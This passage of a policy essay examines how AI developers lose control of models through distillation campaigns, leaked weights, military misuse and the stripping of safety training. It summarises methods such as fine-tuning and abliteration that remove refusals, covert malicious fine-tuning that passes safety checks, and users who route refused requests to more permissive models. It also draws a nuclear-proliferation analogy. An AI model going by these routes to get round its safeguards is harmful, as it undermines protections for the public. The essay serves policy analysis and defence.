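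In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind against it in the letter, which Reuters saw.

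By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Its figures for five of them cover different lengths of time:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
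| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | No dates given | Over 400,000 requests | Over 1,500 |

The two counts for Alibaba, 29 million and 151 million exchanges, overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The gap between them suggests that either Alibaba's use grew greatly after the period that Anthropic described to the senators, or Anthropic missed much of it at the time. Alibaba's use peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

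Anthropic says Moonshot, which sells access to its own model, Kimi, silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with some of its customers. Both companies also saved answers from Claude to train their models.

One of Moonshot's customers, whom Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one targeted person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a system for a city's police, including a tool to compare people's movements with police records by national ID number. Anthropic's usage policy bans tracking people without their consent, but these users had never agreed to the policy and did not know it might apply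 to them. Only the company that had opened the accounts could have known both who sent the requests and which model would process them.

Forwarding also exposed users' data to Anthropic, which received live passwords for a Russian government database, internal documents from a Chinese technology company, and names and email addresses from users in the United States and Europe. Customers who chose a Chinese model to keep their data away from American companies may have had it sent to one.

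### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic is accusing competitors, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Distillation is also difficult to prove from the finished model. Hopkins and colleagues explain that different systems can produce the same output, so an answer doesn't reliably show where a model learned it. The evidence therefore depends heavily on account and traffic records. Anthropic says request data linked some accounts to particular researchers, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms.

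The US government has made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. The agencies say these companies had extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

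The advisory contains at least one clear mistake. The agencies say DeepSeek copied capabilities from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The error may concern only the dates, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of every detail, especially since the agencies may have got much of their information from the developers.

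China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that Washington is applying a double standard. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Alibaba had not answered the same newspaper's request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

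The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique, but its defence of the technique does not address Anthropic's complaints about fraudulent accounts, stolen payment details and customers' private data. It seems very likely that several Chinese companies used Claude on a large scale despite Anthropic's ban. How much their models learned from Claude is far less certain, because this cannot be determined from the number of exchanges.

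### What a developer can still stop

Anthropic had far more control over its models sold through clouds and resellers than over Claude Gov on the military's classified systems. It could read much of the traffic, filter requests and close accounts, but it often did not know who was using its models. In one case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have seemed to come from a legitimate business.

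Closing accounts cuts off their access immediately, but the effect may not last. In February Anthropic described one network that resold access and had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts open at once. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that had given dozens of life-science researchers, some with military ties, access to Claude from regions Anthropic does not serve. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept using Claude through partners that keep no record of prompts. There are good reasons not to keep these records, such as protecting a hospital's patient data, but an investigator would need them.

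Anthropic discovered that platform because a live filter, which did not depend on the researcher's identity, had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on a dangerous virus. The platform's operator responded by using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so the researchers could still get help with the work that Anthropic most wanted to prevent.

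Zhipu did much the same when it wanted to copy hacking skills. It first tried Fable 5, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. The safeguards did not fully prevent distillation, since the three US agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations. That suggests that limiting access to selected customers deters large-scale copying better than banning a region does, though it also excludes almost everyone.

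Developers could learn about such users sooner if they and the clouds compared what they see. A cloud company might notice hundreds of new customers paying in the same way, while a developer notices that their prompts are nearly identical. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers, cloud platforms and services that combine many models share this kind of information. Anthropic already shares some with other developers and clouds. But innocent customers would have less privacy, and they could lose access at several companies because one wrongly suspected them.

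The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This could work when banned distillers would just open new accounts. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would unknowingly get worse answers and might rely on them. The recommendation is also odd coming from the NSA, because lawyers for its parent department had argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models.

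None of these measures can recover answers that a competitor has already collected. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers in training three versions of Qwen, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models that others distil from it. Anthropic can close every account it traces to Alibaba, but it cannot control what people do with Qwen.

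## Llama after its weights left Meta

Meta has distributed copies of its Llama models since the first version in 2023, so it can't stop someone from using one by closing an account. Its control over the models failed when someone leaked the first version to the public, when researchers tied to China's army used Llama despite Meta's terms, and when users altered the models so they stopped refusing harmful requests.

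### The leak of the first LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it and accepted a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta approved applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. Approved applicants received the weights, so they could examine the model's internals and fine-tune it.

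A week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the online forum 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which has no central copy to delete because people who download the files also share pieces of them with others. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that somebody also filed a request to add the torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

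Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

The leak was a bypass because Meta's approval process formally remained in place. Meta could learn who received the first copies by checking applicants, but it could not stop recipients from sharing the file. When outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in 2026, their access could be revoked because the model ran on someone else's servers. Meta could not do the same with Llama because people had their own copies of the weights.

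Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the public but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. Anyone could download the torrent, but a company that cared about the licence would have avoided it.

### What takedown notices could reach

On March 20, 2023, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), accusing a project called llama-dl of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. Many users had made their own copies of the project. The firm said it had reviewed a sample and believed that most or all of the copies also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

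One email therefore affected hundreds of copies of the project, but only temporarily. Under US law, a user who thinks a takedown is mistaken can send a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court. The llama-dl user argued that the content did not qualify for copyright, GitHub restored it, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

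Meta had a reason to avoid a lawsuit. A computer calculates a model's weights from enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people outside the company, so a court might have decided that copyright does not protect the weights. Such a ruling would also have weakened Meta's position in later disputes over its models.

The notices could make LLaMA harder to find on websites that obey US law, but people could still share the torrent and keep the copies they already had. Meta soon gave up this kind of restriction. In July 2023 it let almost anyone, including businesses, download Llama 2 and relied on licence terms to limit how they used it.

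### A military ban and China's army

Llama 2's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for weapons development. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 2024) reported that researchers tied to the People's Liberation Army had nevertheless built a military tool on a Llama model.

The main evidence was a paper in which six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described fine-tuning Llama into ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. In a second paper, two researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. A third paper described using Llama to help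 police process large amounts of data.

The papers are good evidence that the researchers used Llama, since they had little reason to invent it, but much weaker evidence that the army gained anything. The ChatBIT team reported outperforming some other models but did not explain how it measured performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. The team had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". She doubted that they had achieved much.

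It is also unclear which model the team used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B but say Meta released it in February 2023, when only the first LLaMA existed. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. Meta had not permitted the work with either model. If the team used the first LLaMA, the relevant restriction was the noncommercial research licence rather than Llama 2's military ban, and the team may well have got the weights through the leak.

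Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson also said that one outdated American model was unimportant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Neither explained how Meta could have enforced the ban. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the same enforcement difficulty with Llama 3, whose terms also prohibited military use.

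Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. One of them, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. It extended the offer to other allies in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

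Some partners were already building on Llama, so the arrangements probably predated the news report, though the timing raises the suspicion that Meta was trying to repair its reputation in Washington. Nothing suggests that the government forced Meta to change its rule, so this was not an override.

The announcement mainly gave American agencies permission, because anyone could already download the weights. A contractor like Lockheed Martin would have risked a lawsuit by ignoring the licence, while China's Academy of Military Science had little to fear from Meta. The ban on military use therefore did less to restrain China's military, which Meta most wanted to exclude, than the militaries it was most willing to supply.

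Clegg argued that some open model would become a global standard, like the Linux operating system, and that democracies would benefit if it were American. Fortune (2024) read his post as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. Clegg's argument has some force, but rival armies can also use a global standard. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar".

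### Removing a model's refusals

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Every downloaded copy kept that training, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

Researchers showed early on that undoing a chat model's safety training takes little computing power or data. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used as few as ten examples to retrain a small Llama 2 model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*).

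These models are now obsolete, but removing refusals has become easier. A newer method, abliteration, edits the weights directly instead of training the model on new examples. It grew out of a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses. The Financial Times used a free program called Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison, a topic the original refused to discuss.

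| Test | Model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 chat, largest version | Under $200 | Refusals fell to about 1% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 chat, smallest version | Ten examples | Fully harmful answers rose from under 1% to 50% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ten examples, under $0.20 | Fully harmful answers rose from about 2% to 89% |
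| Financial Times, 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | The model answered questions it had refused |
| Anthropic, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About $1,200 | The model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests |

The last row concerns a much larger and more capable Chinese model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the cost, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the result.

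Most people don't have to do even this much work, because they can download a model somebody else has altered. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. He had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

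Download counts are a poor measure of harm. Some people want these models for pornography, and security researchers and police have legitimate uses for them, such as simulating an attack they hope to prevent. NPR also reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The models run on users' own computers, so no one, including the original developer, can count how often this happens.

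Meta again sent a legal notice, this time to the Heretic project. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post, reports that the project removed its altered Llama models after Meta's representative contacted it. Users kept whatever they had already downloaded. The project also set up a copy of its code on a German site and planned more copies.

Hosting sites can refuse to distribute altered models. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that many similar models remained, including others from the same person, and that the company would not explain the difference. Its policy prohibits models designed for malicious hacking, but a model without refusals may not have been designed for any particular purpose. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at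 the University of Surrey, thinks free distribution still matters because, although a determined criminal can remove safeguards without help, many other people would not bother.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

Qi and colleagues altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never released, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service lets customers upload training examples and use the resulting model through an API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites this result to argue that keeping weights private does not fix the basic weakness.

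Gomes is right that fine-tuning can remove refusals from closed models, but he gives too little weight to what the developer can do about it. The developer can inspect the training examples, test the fine-tuned model before the customer gets it, filter its answers and delete it if something goes wrong. Meta could do none of these things with a copy of Llama that someone had downloaded.

Inspection can miss malicious fine-tuning. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's service on data that looked harmless example by example. The resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time and passed the safety checks the team tried. A developer that hosts its model can respond to such a finding by changing its checks for every later customer. However, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks,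 We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that nobody can effectively update an open-weight model's safeguards after its release.

### Defences built in before release

A developer that publishes weights therefore has to build its defences into the model before release. It can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) on data without material relevant to biological weapons.

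The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The models did not get worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so an attacker who finds the right documents can get around much of the protection.

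Filtering is also less promising for hacking than for biology. Zhuo and colleagues explain that many cyberattacks depend on general skill at writing code and reasoning about systems, rather than on memorised examples. A developer can't remove that skill without ruining the model as a programming assistant. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without harmful knowledge may also be too "naive" to notice when someone is using it maliciously.

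In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks and adjusts the weights so that later fine-tuning is less likely to remove the model's safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported safeguards that survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The International AI Safety Report found that later attacks needed very few examples to reverse such techniques. Barnett and colleagues rate models that resist dangerous fine-tuning as "low" in technological readiness, their category for ideas without a working prototype.

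OpenAI combined filtering with a test of what an attacker might achieve. Before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it on hacking competitions.

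The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not advance the field much. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to go ahead with the release.

This was a much more useful test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, because the researchers assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But the researchers could try only the methods that existed in 2025, while the weights will be available to people who invent better ones. Comparing each new release with existing open models also allows risk to accumulate, because each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little, and the next model is then compared with a higher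 baseline.

Meta now has a similar policy. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Meta assesses models before publishing them and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Keeping the weights private is still the only well-developed defence for models that fail such a test.

### Weights that developers try to keep

A private model also has to be protected from thieves. The main framework for this comes from the research organisation RAND, where Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

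1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

Reaching RAND's fifth level of weight security would take years and require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. It did not claim protection against states that specifically targeted it or against the most sophisticated insiders, which leaves it well short of that level. Barnett and colleagues rate weight security as "medium" in readiness, meaning it still needs significant work in practice.

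LLaMA probably leaked through someone whom Meta had approved. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked one of the company's older models. These are the clearest public losses of weights, and neither involved a foreign intelligence service breaking into a laboratory. However, they became known because somebody posted the files publicly. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret and run the model on its own computers, so the public record is a poor guide to how often theft happens.

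A thief would also get a working model without the filters and account checks that the developer applies on its own servers. A company that distils a model instead has to train its own copy, which may have only part of the original's ability.

### The dispute over open release

The case against open release has strengthened as the models have improved. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vonk reports that the model built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's code in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

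Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to withdraw it or improve its safeguards.

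Supporters of open release point out that the predicted disaster has not happened. On October 6, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair reply to the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

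Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, which would also create more customers for his chips. Downloaded models have a practical advantage for a country that cannot train its own, because no foreign government can switch them off the way Fable 5 was switched off for its users in June.

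Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions may move AI use to places where nobody can monitor it, such as offshore providers and employees' private accounts. His best evidence is about chips. One network, for example, smuggled at least $160 million worth of them despite US export controls. This makes his argument about models plausible but doesn't prove it. He does not want unrestricted release either, and proposes building checks into the chips that run models. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of such mechanisms as low.

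One developer's restraint also achieves less when others publish similar models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) states its conclusion in its title. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restrictions on Mythos kept the best model from defenders just as attackers were getting nearly comparable ones for free. He is right about defenders who could not join Anthropic's programme, but its partners used their head start to fix hundreds of flaws.

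Restrictions can also weaken safety research. AISI uses open weights for some of its work because certain studies require access to a model's internals. Arditi's discovery about refusals came from this kind of research. It made safeguards easier to remove, but it also showed developers how fragile those safeguards were. Without open weights, outside researchers can examine only what a developer allows them to see, even when checking the developer's safety claims.

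Older or less dangerous open models may be enough for much of researchers' work. When researchers need a powerful model, the developer could give the weights only to those it approves. Meta tried this with LLaMA, but doing so now would require much better security than an application form and a licence.

Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to find many flaws, but repairing them takes longer, as slow open-source patching during Anthropic's programme showed.

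## Canada's reactor and India's 1974 nuclear test

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device underground, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had agreed in 1956 to give it. The United States had sold India heavy water for the reactor. India had promised both countries to use what they supplied for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that the explosion was peaceful. Canada could stop helping India but could not take back the reactor, just as Meta could not take back a downloaded copy of Llama.

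### How a research reactor makes plutonium

When a uranium atom in a reactor's fuel splits, it releases neutrons. Some of them split more uranium atoms, which keeps the reaction going. Others enter atoms of uranium-238, the most common kind, which turn into plutonium over the following days. Any reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore makes plutonium, whatever the reactor's purpose. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki needed only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (Milhollin, 1987), an article on the legal rights of India's suppliers.

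Neutrons leave a splitting atom too fast to split many others, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them down. Ordinary water does this but absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a reaction. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer. A country that has heavy water can therefore run a reactor without building a plant to enrich uranium.

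Canada's heavy-water research reactor, NRX, was the model for India's. *Canada’s Nuclear Industry*, from the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigns on nuclear issues, says NRX had an international reputation as the world's most efficient producer of plutonium.

The plutonium stays mixed into the used fuel until someone extracts it, which takes several months in a heavily shielded plant. The owner also decides how long to leave the fuel in the reactor. Fuel removed early contains plutonium better suited to weapons, so an outsider who can check when the fuel comes out learns something about the owner's plans.

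### Two promises without inspection

Rubinoff (2002), in *Canada's Re-engagement with India*, describes how Canada insisted in March 1955 that a reluctant India accept Canadian nuclear technology, after a cabinet discussion that another historian calls "perfunctory". Canada hoped to strengthen a friendship, pre-empt the Soviet Union and show off its engineering. The two governments signed the reactor agreement on April 28, 1956. Under the terms summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing and building the reactor and would train Indian staff, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials.

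The US Atomic Energy Commission approved the sale of 11 short tons of heavy water, on top of 10 it had already authorised. The total of 21 short tons is about 19 tonnes, which matches Milhollin's figure for the reactor's full stock.

Canada's protection was a simple clause that the reactor was for "peaceful purposes only", according to *CANDU or CANDON'T*, a history of Canada's reactor exports (Bratt, 1998). India promised the United States that it would use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". That wording appears in a cable that David Schneider, the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in New Delhi, sent on the day of the test (Schneider, 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*).

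Both were end-use assurances, and neither came with international inspection. Suppliers later routinely asked for a pledge and inspection together, as Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987) explains. *Canada/India Atom Plant*, a newsreel about the signing, said that once the reactor was running, "India will have complete control".

Canada tried to add some safeguards in February 1960, the year the reactor started. The US State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), a memo of conversations with the Canadian diplomat Harry Williamson, summarises a confidential letter to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru from Canada's envoy. Under the letter's terms, Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use any plutonium produced in them only for peaceful purposes. India would keep the records, carry out its own inspections and count the fuel once a year.

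Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel. The reactor would also burn Indian fuel, and both sides recognised that nobody could tell which fuel the plutonium had come from.

The American official who heard this told Williamson that the Canadians had no safeguards. Williamson replied a few days later that India might otherwise have finished the reactor without Canadian supervision and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. Canada feared that the reactor would then fail and damage its reputation, so by 1960 withdrawing looked worse for Canada than for India.

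Canadian officials also worried about competitors. One later admitted of the early sales, "We knew that reactor was naked", but said the commercial staff kept warning that the Indians would "get it elsewhere". That fear is more plausible for the power reactors Canada sold India in the 1960s, when it wanted repeat business and other countries were selling too, than for 1955, when Canada was doing the persuading.

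According to Weiss's *India and the NPT*, Nehru said in 1948 that India should develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but he had also warned that if the nation were compelled to use it otherwise, possibly "no pious sentiments" would stop it.

### Warnings before the test

Canadian inspectors visited the site and were alarmed by what they found in 1968. Firstpost, drawing on a declassified US telegram, reports that some fuel had spent so little time in the reactor that it could yield weapons-grade plutonium. The Canadians thought India could produce up to 12 kilograms a year, enough for two bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

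In October 1970 the United States told India in a formal note that it would not regard explosives made with plutonium from CIRUS as a peaceful use, whatever India's purpose. At about the same time, India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified records, includes a cable in which Canadian officials said that the lack of statistics had led Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau to warn India directly that Canadian plutonium should not go into "any kind of nuclear device".

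Trudeau put his warning to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in writing in 1971, but India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosions, according to another National Security Archive collection. Neither supplier could add a definition to the 1956 agreements without India's consent. They could only say how they would respond to a test, and Schneider recalled that Washington had not decided on a response. In March 1972 he told a Canadian diplomat that punitive measures would depend on whether a test broke existing agreements.

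By then the suppliers could see little of the programme. In 1972 Canada's regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. But the head of Canada's state nuclear company, who had recently visited, saw "no chance" of a test while the current leaders were in office. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India grew suspicious because Indian officials were keeping him out of their laboratories, but US intelligence agencies did not pursue his report. The agencies' own review after the test found that they had felt "no sense of urgency" about India, which ranked low among the Nixon administration's concerns.

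In February 1972, State Department analysts correctly predicted that India would probably call an explosive device "peaceful" and claim that it complied with the agreements.

### Whether a "peaceful" explosion kept the promise

On May 18, 1974, India set off an implosion device more than 100 metres underground, according to *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*. Two hours later, at 10 a.m., India's foreign secretary called in the senior US diplomat in New Delhi to announce a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

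Neither agreement defined "peaceful" or mentioned explosives, which left India room to argue that its test was allowed. Under the American wording, an experiment could also be described as "research". Civilian nuclear explosions were a respectable idea at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear devices to move earth. Schneider found that Indian officials had been fairly open. A year before the test, Gandhi had said publicly that India was studying the effects of nuclear explosives as part of its work on peaceful uses.

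Historians and officials still disagree about whether India broke its commitments. Rubinoff writes that India "had broken no agreement with Ottawa". Ralph Lysyshyn, a Canadian foreign ministry official, told Parliament's Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade (*FAIT Committee Meeting*, 1998) that India "chose to totally disregard its commitments".

Lysyshyn's reading of the promise is more convincing. A device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, as the Americans had told India in 1970, so a promise that allowed such devices would have given the suppliers almost no protection. Jurgensen (1974), the French ambassador in New Delhi, reported five days after the test that hardly anyone, even in India, took the peaceful label seriously. The arms control expert Joseph Cirincione, quoted in Dawn, says India now admits that it was testing a weapon design. But Rubinoff's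 view shows that the drafters left the promise open to different readings. A phrase ruling out all nuclear explosives would have removed India's best defence.

Inspection alone would not have settled whether a peaceful explosive was allowed. An inspector might have reported that India was taking plutonium from CIRUS to build an explosive, and India could have agreed and called the explosive peaceful. The suppliers needed a clear ban on all nuclear explosives as well as a way to check compliance.

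The United States had a further problem, because India's promise to it covered only the heavy water. After the test, the State Department argued that India had mixed American heavy water with its own, so nobody could trace the plutonium "conclusively" to the American supply. This excuse was weak, because the department conceded that the reactor had held only American heavy water when it started up, and a reactor of this type loses about 0.3% a year. Unless India had deliberately removed the original stock, more than 95% of it was still there in 1974.

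Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, was blunter in private. In June 1974 he admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion; World Food Conference'* (1974).

### What Canada could still stop

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once, along with most aid other than food and fertiliser. Its ministers then spent two years looking for terms on which to resume cooperation. Trudeau supported a draft agreement written by the foreign ministry, but the new foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, led the opposition to it in cabinet. Canada ended nuclear cooperation in May 1976.

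Canada's withdrawal hurt India most where a project was unfinished. Canadian staff stopped work on the second of two power reactors in Rajasthan, and India could not start it until 1981, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996). Even for that reactor, the Soviet Union replaced some of the fuel and equipment that Canada had stopped sending.

CIRUS was already complete, India could make its own fuel for it, and the reactor needed little new heavy water, so India kept it running until 2010. By then it had produced enough material for dozens of warheads, according to Global Security Review. India also built Dhruva, a larger reactor modelled on CIRUS, which has operated since 1985 and makes 20 to 25 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year.

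The suppliers had transferred knowledge along with the equipment. The United States alone had trained more than 1,000 Indian scientists, and Milhollin remarks that there was no way to make them forget what they had learned. India copied Canada's Rajasthan design for two reactors at Madras. Because Canada had not forbidden copying, India could call the reactors its own and keep them free of inspection.

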